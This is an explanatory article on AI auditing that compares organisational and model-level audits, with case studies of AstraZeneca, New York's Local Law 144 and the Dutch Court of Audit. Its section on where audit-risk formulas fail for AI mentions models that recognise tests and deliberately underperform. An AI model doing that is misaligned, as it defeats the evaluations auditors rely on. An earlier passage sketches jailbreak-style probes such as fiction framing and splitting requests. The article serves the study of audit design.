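# Combining organisational oversight and model-level inspection in AI auditing

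## What an audit of an organisation and an audit of a model each examine

AI auditing is the independent examination of AI systems and of the organisations that build or use them. The name and many of the methods come from financial auditing, in which outside accountants check a company's books for investors who cannot check them themselves. A company that releases a chatbot knows how it trained the model, which tests it ran and who approved the release, but customers, regulators and insurers, like those investors, mostly know what the company tells them. An auditor can try to narrow this gap in knowledge by examining the company or the model, and people use the word "audit" for both.

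### Audits, evaluations and certificates

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit largely by its purpose. A qualified party methodically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that other people can trust that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) also define an audit as independent and based on criteria set in advance. Under both definitions, an audit provides assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check a claim themselves.

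"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Someone who asks a chatbot a thousand questions and reports the score has done an evaluation. The score becomes audit evidence when an auditor compares it with a claim or a standard, checks how it was produced, and takes responsibility for a conclusion that outsiders can use.

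In certification, an authorised body decides and declares that a product or organisation meets a standard. Verma and colleagues describe, for example, the "notified bodies" under the EU AI Act, which are independent organisations that examine the documentation and procedures behind certain high-risk systems and determine whether they conform. An audit can inform such a decision, but it can also end in a mixed or damning opinion and no certificate.

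### One chatbot, two audits

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot and claims that it will refuse to help users write malicious software.

In an organisational audit, which many sources call a governance audit, the auditor asks who decided on the release, which tests the company's own rules required, and whether staff ran them. Much of this work concerns controls, which are rules, procedures or technical safeguards meant to prevent or detect a failure. Examples include a rule that no model is released without a signed safety review and a filter that blocks suspicious requests.

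In a model audit, the auditor tries to get the chatbot's underlying model to write malicious code. The auditor asks for it directly, presents the request as fiction, or splits it into harmless-looking pieces. With enough access, the auditor may also study the training data or the computations that lead to a refusal.

| | Organisational audit | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Decisions, controls, responsibilities, records | Behaviour, capabilities, training data, internals |
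| Evidence | Policies, minutes, test reports, logs, interviews | Model outputs, test scores, training data, internal computations |
| Method | Questioning staff, inspecting documents, repeating a control to see if it works | Benchmarks, adversarial probing, analysis of internals |
| Typical question | Did anyone with the power to stop the release read the safety results? | Can a determined user get working malicious code? |

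An audit of an organisation and an audit of its model can reach different conclusions. The company may have followed every one of its rules and still release a chatbot that stops refusing harmful requests when they are written in Welsh, because nobody thought to cover languages in the rules. Or the chatbot may pass every probe even though the company skipped its safety review. That result is reassuring about this chatbot, but if the company skips the review again, its next one may be released with problems that the review would have caught.

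Some audits fall between these two types. A system-level audit examines what surrounds the model in use, such as access controls, filters, logging and incident response. An application audit examines a particular product and its effects on people. Several authors have proposed combining such audits in layers.

### Who audits, against what, and with what access

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, while independent third parties carry out external ones. Internal auditors usually see more and can step in while developers are still building. But their audits are less credible. Verma and colleagues note that organisations conduct internal audits in very different ways and rarely share the results with anyone outside. External auditors are more credible but often lack access. They may also begin only after release, when harm can spread while the company works on a remedy.

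Auditors also differ in what they compare the evidence with. In a compliance audit, they compare it with a fixed requirement, such as the company's rule about signed safety reviews. In a risk audit, they ask the more open question of what could go wrong and whether anyone is managing it. A compliance auditor could pass the chatbot that fails in Welsh because no rule mentioned Welsh. A risk auditor might think of that failure, though no checklist guarantees it.

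An auditor can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, much as a paying customer can. Brundage and colleagues describe this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Grey-box access adds some inside information, such as the model's intermediate reasoning or the probabilities it gave to alternative words. White-box access gives the auditor the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and full access to the model's internals. The auditor can then trace what happens inside the model when it refuses a request, or retrain a copy to see whether the model still has a capability that it refuses to use.

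All three terms describe access only to the model. An auditor with complete white-box access may never see the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. To examine that decision, the auditor needs governance records and staff interviews, which Brundage and colleagues list alongside model internals, training processes and the allocation of computing power.

### Audits of "systems" that measure only the model

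Auditors do not always examine what the title of their audit names. For their review *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, published in August 2026, Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58. They kept only documents that dealt with how parts of an AI system work together, or how the system works with its surroundings, so the audits in this set should have looked beyond the model.

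Technical performance was the quality assessed most often, appearing in 69% of the reviewed documents, and most of the performance measures applied to the model alone. Many documents then treated those figures as the performance of the whole system. The reviewers cite a 2025 study by DeGrave and colleagues, which was presented as an audit of melanoma-classification systems but reported model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of real melanomas that the classifier flags. High sensitivity is valuable, but it does not show whether the clinic's software delivers the images intact or what the doctor does after seeing the flag. Brundage and colleagues would call it an abstraction error to treat the model's performance as the system's.

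Davis and colleagues rarely found qualities that belong to the system as a whole. Compatibility between components appeared in 10.3% of the documents, completeness in 8.6%, and oversight, meaning clear authority over decisions, in 6.9%.

In the same review, Davis and colleagues set three conditions for an audit, taken from aerospace, where auditors have checked the integration of components since the 1960s: the auditor is external and independent, the process follows a standard or certification scheme, and tests take place at the level where the fault would occur. Nearly 75% of the documents they reviewed used an internal approach, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. They concluded that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. They counted the third condition as met because their selection criteria required it, but that is hard to reconcile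 with their own melanoma example.

The review is weak evidence of current practice at the largest AI companies. Its database searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic literature. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one, and general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together made up only 29.3% of the set. The review is better evidence of what researchers tend to examine. Access probably explains part of that tendency, since outsiders can often reach a model but seldom the workflow around it.

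### How financial auditors combine two kinds of test

Accountants have long had to combine evidence about an organisation's procedures with evidence about what those procedures produce. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard on responding to risk, *AS 2301*, divides an auditor's procedures into tests of controls and substantive procedures, which test the accounts directly.

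If a firm requires a second manager to approve every payment, an auditor can test that control by picking some payments and looking for the second approval, or by repeating the approval steps independently. To test the accounts directly, the auditor checks whether the goods arrived and the amount paid matches the invoice.

Tests of controls and direct tests of the accounts cannot simply replace each other. An auditor who finds no wrong payments cannot conclude that the rule for approving payments works, because the PCAOB requires direct evidence about the control. Every significant account also needs some direct testing, however good the controls are. For some figures, such as transactions that exist only as electronic records or estimates produced by complex models, direct testing is not enough and the auditor has to test the controls as well.

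Auditors also rank evidence about controls. Asking staff ranks lowest, below watching them work, inspecting documents and repeating the control oneself, and is never enough on its own. For the chatbot, an interview with the head of safety therefore counts for less than rerunning part of the company's safety review and comparing the results.

Auditors use the results of each kind of test to guide the other. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling, gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm what they owe and finds many errors. The auditor may then need to reconsider how far to trust the controls over sales. The inference from a broken control to errors in the books is weaker, because a payment made without the required approval may still be proper. A broken control is therefore a reason to look harder, but it does not prove that the books are wrong.

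Auditors can use one sample to check both whether each payment was approved and whether it was accurate. They make the sample large enough for the more demanding test and judge the two results separately. The manual of the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, includes guidance on "multipurpose tests" that use a common sample to check several controls and accounts (GAO, 2026).

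### The audit risk formula

Behind this planning is a piece of arithmetic. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. In simplified form:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is how susceptible the accounts are to a material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

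An appendix to AS 2315 sets out the multiplication and splits detection risk into one factor for detailed tests and another for the auditor's other direct procedures. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* likewise describes the risk that a misstatement reaches the accounts as the product of inherent and control risk. The PCAOB offers the formula as a planning aid and warns that it does not include every factor.

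For the chatbot, the equivalent of a "misstatement" is a serious fault, such as a style of request that reliably produces malicious code. In this example, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of passing a chatbot that has such a fault, and the inherent risk is 80%. All the numbers in the example are assumptions.

Suppose the auditor has tested the company's safety review and judges that it would miss the fault a quarter of the time. Control risk is then 25%, and the detection risk that the auditor can afford is

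0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.25, or 25%.

Now suppose the auditor has seen nothing of the company's procedures. In accounting, an auditor without sufficient evidence about a control must set control risk at the maximum. At 100%, the sum becomes

0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 1.00) = 0.0625, or 6.25%.

We can convert these percentages into numbers of probes by assuming that each probe of the model has a 5% chance of finding an existing fault, independently of the others. The chance that *n* probes all miss the fault is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 25% at 28 probes and below 6.25% at 55.

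| Control risk | Detection risk the auditor can afford | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 28 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 41 |
| 100% | 6.25% | 55 |

So evidence about the organisation roughly halves the model testing needed. This reduction depends on the organisational evidence being good, and the 25% is a judgement; the corresponding table in AS 2315 labels it the auditor's "subjective assessment". The number of probes is just as sensitive to how likely each one is to find the fault. If that probability is 1% instead of 5%, the auditor needs 138 probes in the favourable case and 276 in the other.

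### Where the formula fails for AI

The weakest assumption is that the probes are independent. Probes written by one team, or generated by one program, tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the 5% is an average across two halves of the possible faults. Each probe has a 10% chance of finding a fault in the first half and no chance of finding one in the second, because every probe is in English and the second half appear only in other languages. Then the chance of missing the fault is 50% with either 55 probes or 5,000. With no evidence about controls, the audit risk is about 40% instead of the planned 5%. Under a PCAOB rule on the same mistake in accounting, doing more of a procedure does not help unless the evidence from it is reliable and relevant.

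A capable model may also behave differently when an auditor examines it, whereas an invoice stays the same. Brundage and colleagues expect deliberate underperformance by AI systems to become more likely as capabilities grow. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the 5% figure is wrong for the models that matter most, and repeating the probe will not correct it. Financial auditors vary their timing and sometimes arrive unannounced, which works against people who tidy up before a visit. Surprise works less well on a model when the wording of the probe can reveal that it is a test.

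Multiplying control risk by detection risk also treats them as separate. The PCAOB calls them "independent risks", but in an AI audit the evidence for both may come from the same company. The staff who choose which version of the chatbot the auditor may probe could also keep the logs that the auditor reads. If they hand over a version with the filter switched on, and the logs leave out the customers who have it switched off, both levels of the audit will lead to the same wrong conclusion. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits at lower levels of assurance rely more heavily on information from the company. Accountants can partly address this problem through third-party confirmation, such as writing to the customers who supposedly owe the money, but an AI auditor has fewer third parties to contact.

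Some risks leave no trace in the model being tested. If someone steals a copy of the chatbot's weights, the original will answer every probe as it did before, but the thief can run the copy without the company's filters. This is a realistic worry, since Brundage and colleagues count at least two leading AI companies that have already lost AI research to theft. To judge the risk, an auditor has to look at who can access the weights, how the company stores them and whether anyone would notice a theft.

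The same goes for a model that the company has not mentioned. In financial auditing, an auditor who confirms the debts in a ledger will never discover a debt that is missing from it. Under AS 2315, auditors should sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. For an AI company, the closest equivalent may be the records of its computing hardware. An auditor can compare the total computing time with the disclosed training runs and deployments, and ask what used the remainder.

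## AstraZeneca and New York City: audits at one level only

In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca hired outside auditors to examine how it governed its use of AI. The auditors interviewed staff and read documents but tested none of the company's models. New York City has taken almost the opposite approach to software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use such software to commission an audit that compares how the software assesses people of different sexes and races. The auditor can complete the audit without asking what the company does with the results.

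### Fourteen weeks of interviews and documents

AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects by urgency. In November 2020 it published ethical principles under which its use of data and AI should be secure, explainable, fair, accountable and good for society. It then wrote a more detailed compliance document and an online playbook for staff, and set up a board to review high-risk uses. It commissioned the audit, which took place in the last quarter of 2021, to find out how far the business had adopted the principles.

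In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe how AstraZeneca prepared for and went through this audit. They observed the process for 12 months, sitting in on meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people for one to two hours each. They disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. They describe the auditor only as a leading professional services firm because a confidentiality agreement prevents them from naming it.

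The auditors examined AstraZeneca's overall structures and processes, then looked at selected AI projects in depth. Even in the project reviews, they concentrated on people and processes. They interviewed key decision-makers, read samples of documentation and asked how staff had collected and cleaned their data. They did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs in detail. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

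The work took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, equivalent to three or four people working full time. Mökander and Floridi call it relatively light-touch and write that the assessment relied on "management representation", meaning what the company's managers told and showed the auditors. Financial auditors would also want to repeat some of the controls themselves.

### What the auditors learned about the company

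AstraZeneca's staff disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal audit team worried that a narrow definition would leave risks unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

AstraZeneca used a list of examples to settle what the rules covered. The list excluded t-tests, which are routine checks of whether the averages of two groups differ, but included an automated statistical test that helped assign patients to different arms of a clinical trial.

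The list helped managers classify a system they already had in mind, but it did not give the company an inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to identify and select projects for the in-depth reviews, and reviewing those projects would not reveal systems the business had left out. If managers think of a system as ordinary analytics, they will not offer it to the auditors. They could also offer only their best-run projects, though Mökander and Floridi do not report that anyone did so.

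Decentralisation also made the audit harder. Each business area could govern AI in its own way, as long as it respected the published principles. The research division built many of its own systems and tended to think of risks to patients. The commercial division relied more on analytics software as a means to an end and tended to think of financial and contractual risks. Two teams could therefore both report that they had assessed a system's risk and mean different things. Mökander and Floridi suggest using the same procedures everywhere to check legal compliance, and adapting the more open-ended questions about risk to each division.

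AstraZeneca took more than six months to formulate its principles and another year to embed them in the business. When the auditors arrived, parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document, a problem that testing a model could not have revealed.

The auditors also had trouble with systems that AstraZeneca had bought. The compliance document called for robust, inclusive training data, but neither the company nor the auditors could fully see what data suppliers had used. When a system's training data came up in one meeting, an employee said, "We don't have access to that data." Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company applies the rules only to its in-house systems, its staff may outsource sensitive projects.

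### What they could not learn about the models

The auditors used open-ended questions about how to measure results instead of a yes-or-no checklist. For example, they asked what evidence could show that a system was fair or robust. Mökander and Floridi thought the most useful discussions came when the company's experts and the auditors debated how to measure these qualities, but nobody went on to measure them.

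Suppose that the software for sorting side-effect reports gives low priority to reports in clumsy English. The auditors could find a validation plan, a named owner and a signed approval, and still miss the fault. To find it, someone would have to run similar reports in good and clumsy English through the software and compare the rankings. This invented example fits Mökander and Floridi's conclusion that a process audit can verify claims about a company's quality management, but not about the effects self-learning systems may have over time. Certification of a company's management system has a similar limit.

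They also did not measure whether the audit changed the behaviour of any AI system, but they did see it change people's behaviour. Because the auditors were coming, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas began to build the procedures they would need to show. The results were meant for decision-makers inside AstraZeneca, so the audit gave patients and regulators little assurance.

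### How New York calculates bias

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

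In *The Rules of the City of New York*, the city defines a group's selection rate as the number of its members who move forward divided by the number who applied. The auditor then calculates an impact ratio:

**impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group**

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job.

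| Group | Applied | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

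Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice has an adverse impact on a group. This is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. If only 30 of the women had moved forward, the ratio would be 0.60, and the employer could still comply by publishing it.

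This calculation requires little more than a table of applicants, their groups and their results. The auditor doesn't even need black-box access, because they never have to test the tool on CVs.

### What the impact ratio leaves out

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a company gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decision and two interviews 30% each, the law covers the tool. A second company buys the same tool but gives the score and the two interviews equal weight, and never lets the score overrule other conclusions. It needs no audit, even though the model and any bias in it are the same.

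Managers also decide which scores are good enough. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men and 5 are women, the selection rates are 15% and 5% and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the median for this reason and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

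With selection rates, the auditor may have the opposite problem, because the city's own example counts applicants "selected for an interview after use of" a tool. If managers choose applicants after reading the tool's recommendations, the rates reflect the managers' choices as well as the tool's output. A low ratio could come from a biased tool or from managers who ignore a fair one. An auditor would have to examine how the managers made their decisions to know which.

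Missing data can change the result too. Suppose another 20 people applied in the first example without giving their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the range of possible selection rates for a group by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to it. If *x* people are missing, the range is

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 0.33 (40 ÷ 120) to 0.50 (60 ÷ 120). If the men's rate stays at 0.50, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.00.

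Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Of the impact ratios for which they could calculate a range, 70% might have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, and they accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

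Even the known applicants may not be the employer's own, because an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer publishing the audit. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found some audits in which the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores did not measure how the tool treats real people.

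The law also does not require anyone to act on a bad result. DCWP enforces the duties to audit and publish, while the Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that published audits also explain who reviewed the results and how the employer makes decisions about bias, which would add a small organisational audit to the calculation.

### Who published an audit

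In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators from Cornell University searched for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
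|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Wright and colleagues explain that the compliance rate cannot be inferred from the roughly 5% of employers that published an audit. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it has. It may also be waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. An outsider cannot tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance". When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

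The sample was not typical of all employers. Most of the companies had hired Cornell graduates, often for professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent to candidates after they applied.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have published only the favourable audits. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study in which people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

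Employers have a reason to do that, because a low ratio can help someone sue them for discrimination. A federal discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum fine for failing to comply, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. They also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began looking, although it may have stopped using the tool.

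The later collection by Gerchick and colleagues complicates this suspicion. In 53% of their 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, which shows that many employers and vendors publish unfavourable numbers. This is consistent with the figure of nine in 386, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio puts an audit in the 53%. It is still unknown how many others keep unfavourable numbers private. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

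### The State Comptroller audits the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an organisational audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), he concluded that the enforcement system was "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department.

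Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to DCWP when they published their study. The misrouted calls may help explain this, and applicants often cannot tell whether an employer has used a tool that the law covers. The lack of complaints therefore may not mean that employers were obeying the law.

The Comptroller's team also reviewed 32 companies itself. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors, reports that the team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where DCWP had found one. Some of the 17 may not be violations, since whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. Still, the difference suggests that DCWP was missing cases that another examiner could find.

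Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller criticised DCWP's incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of bias audits. They report that DCWP committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which number 13 according to RiskTemplate. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and may gain business from stricter enforcement.

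In January 2026 DLA Piper warned employers of a greater risk of enforcement, and in April RiskTemplate predicted that the department would look for violations more actively. Both forecasts concern enforcement of the existing audit. If they come true, more employers may publish an impact ratio, but the ratio will still not show how they use the tool or what they do about a bad result.

### The case for a narrow audit

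Each design avoids some of the other's difficulties. Mökander and Floridi argue that process audits need less access to trade secrets than code audits do. Process audits also let a company improve its procedures before it builds the next system, and fixing a fault early is usually cheaper. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a software bug can cost up to 15 times more to fix in testing than in design.

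These are good reasons to audit processes, but they do not justify leaving out model tests altogether. AstraZeneca's auditors were already reviewing some projects in depth, so they could have tested one or two of the models involved, at least those the company had built itself, and compared the results with the documentation.

New York's design is feasible because an auditor can calculate an impact ratio without the model or its training data. Software vendors usually hold both, and the city has power over employers within its borders but not over vendors elsewhere. DCWP (2023) also defended the calculation as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection, which many employers already follow.

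A common formula should also make audits comparable. Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits into one dataset, which would be impossible with confidential interviews. But they needed hundreds of hours to find and process the reports, and 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require, but auditors had chosen the comparison group in different ways.

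Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave it largely to the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the required tests as a minimum set and list data reliability and demographic inclusiveness among the problems. They work for Eticas, an audit company that built software to help employers comply with the law. That such software exists supports the argument that the audit is cheap, but it also shows how little of the audit depends on investigating a particular workplace.

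Still, Wright and colleagues think the law may do some good inside companies. An employer has to measure its results to produce even this one number, and may ask whether it needs the tool at all. Similarly, staff at AstraZeneca began to change their procedures before the auditors arrived.

### Is governance the main point of failure?

An audit at only one level would be easier to defend if that level mattered much more than the other. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) call governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". They argue that systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment, not because bias is unsolvable.

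They offer no count of incidents to support this, only Eticas's experience of assessing more than fifty AI systems in twelve sectors. That experience is useful, but an audit firm's clients are not a representative sample of AI failures. They also don't report how many of those systems caused harm or how anyone established the cause. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only that "many" real failures originate in governance and process controls.

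Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose that Eticas sells AI audits. A buyer who believes that failures come from missing checks has a reason to pay for more of them. But Eticas also sells model tests, so its interest does not clearly favour organisational audits. The paper's main example is a model test, taken from published results for an early version of GPT-4, which measured how often the model revealed email addresses that someone had put in its prompt. It did so in 0% of trials without any examples, 51% after one example of such a disclosure and 84% after three. An auditor could not have learned those rates from interviews unless somebody had already run the test.

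The claim is also hard to test because one failure can have several causes. Suppose a hiring tool favours men because its developers trained it on records of mostly male hires. One investigator could record the cause as biased data, and another as the lack of a fairness check. Both would be right, so the share of incidents attributed to governance would depend on which cause investigators chose to record. They could classify almost any technical fault as a governance failure on the grounds that someone should have caught it.

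The New York evidence gives some support to a revised version of the claim. The law requires a fairness check, yet many of the published audits still contain low impact ratios, so a missing requirement to test cannot fully explain those results. But the law does not require employers to fix the tool, and the Comptroller found that the responsible agency was enforcing the law poorly. Governance may have failed after the test instead of before it. Even this is uncertain, since a low impact ratio does not prove discrimination. The AstraZeneca audit does not settle the matter either, because the auditors found gaps in governance but did not test whether any model had failed.

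A single case, such as the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, can show how failures inside a company lead to harm, but not how common such failures are. To test the Eticas claim, investigators would need a sample of incidents chosen without regard to their causes. For each incident, they could ask whether the company had a suitable check, whether staff carried it out, whether it could have detected the fault, and whether anyone acted on the result. They would need the company's records to answer some of these questions and access to the model to answer others.

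## The Dutch Court of Audit's review of nine government algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) audited nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using for tasks such as awarding benefits, checking passport photos and predicting crime. For each one, it examined both how the agency managed the algorithm and how the algorithm worked. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not, according to the Court's English summary, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

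### Mandate, access and selection

The Court audits the Dutch central government. Every year it examines how ministers account for their spending, operational management and policy results (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). The law gives the Court this task, so unlike the auditors AstraZeneca hired, it does not have to wait for an agency to hire it.

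According to the Court's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the auditors interviewed staff, read documents and looked at the models in use, most of which they could explain in outline.

The Court chose the algorithms itself rather than leaving the choice to the agencies. It looked for algorithms with a large effect on people or businesses and a high chance of careless use, and it wanted a range of policy areas and technical types. Every algorithm also had to be in use, which excluded a model that the government's Benefits department had used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had found that model's use of nationality discriminatory.

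Six of the nine algorithms failed the review, but this does not give a failure rate for the whole government because the Court looked for risky cases. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2023), a list of answers to the lower house of parliament, the Court said it could not estimate that rate because nobody had a complete list of the government's algorithms.

### A framework of 63 questions

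The Netherlands Court of Audit had published its audit framework a year earlier, in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework has five parts, four of which contain questions.

| Part | Questions | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | If outside parties do some of the work, has the agency recorded its agreements with them? |
| Model and data | 24 | How does the agency check that no choice about the model creates bias? |
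| Privacy | 15 | Has the agency carried out a data protection impact assessment, where one applies? |
| IT general controls | 16 | Does the agency change access rights as soon as an employee leaves or changes jobs? |
| Ethics | None of its own | Did stakeholders and end users take part in development? (A model question linked to fairness) |

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks of processing personal data. IT general controls are the basic safeguards for any computer system, such as limits on access, a fixed procedure for changes, and backups. Ethics overlaps with the other four parts, so the Court tagged many of their questions with a principle such as fairness or human autonomy.

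Agencies had to explain and document how they limited each risk. At least two assessors rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then discussed the ratings with the rest of the team. They then judged the remaining risk, which was high by default if a control was ineffective, though they could lower it if the context or another safeguard justified that. This resembles the audit risk formula, except that the assessors used judgement instead of multiplication. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on one or more key elements.

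The audit examined the models less thoroughly than one might expect from the number of questions. Only two of the 12 key elements in the Court's summary chart concern the model and its data, and both are about bias. The Court does not describe its auditors running their own cases through any algorithm. They could see which variables a model used, but they relied on the agency's checks to learn how it affected different groups. Most agencies had done no such checks, and in those cases the Court could say only that it could not rule out bias.

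### Three passes and six failures

| Agency | What the algorithm does | Met the requirements? | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence office (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Fines collection agency (CJIB) | Links number plates to names and addresses | Yes | |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data-sharing body | Compares records to help councils check welfare payments | Yes | |
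| Enterprise Agency | Flags risky applications for COVID-19 business support | No | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps decide on rent benefit | No | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | No | IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for people who are already registered | No | Outsourcing, bias checks, IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Outsourcing, bias checks, privacy, IT controls |
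| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Bias checks, privacy, IT controls |

Weak IT controls were the most common failure. All six agencies lacked a clear view of whether only the right staff could see the data or change the algorithm. An auditor who had studied only the model, or only the agency's division of responsibilities, could easily have missed this.

The Enterprise Agency, for example, points out in the interior ministry's collection of replies, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), that the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) rated its controls over governance, data and the model as fully effective. The agency failed on IT. Despite the model's good rating, the Court found it unclear whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications, because it had not analysed the differences between applications and awards.

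The Inlichtingenbureau met the requirements, but an audit of the bureau alone could not show how the algorithm affected people on welfare, because councils decide what to do with the bureau's signals. In October 2022 the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often councils followed up the signals or whether the signals were correct (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

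### Passport photos: an organisational failure that hid the model

The National Office for Identity Data supplied software that helps officials check passport photos. The software checks whether the head is centred and the right size, and whether the eyes are level. An official makes the final decision and can overrule the software.

An outside supplier had built the software and maintained it under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The Office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked as intended. The Court could not find out either, because its mandate gave it access only to what the Office knew. It warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often, but it had no evidence that it did.

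The Office would have failed a purely organisational audit because of its contract and its missing privacy assessment, but that audit would not have shown whether the software treated anyone unfairly.

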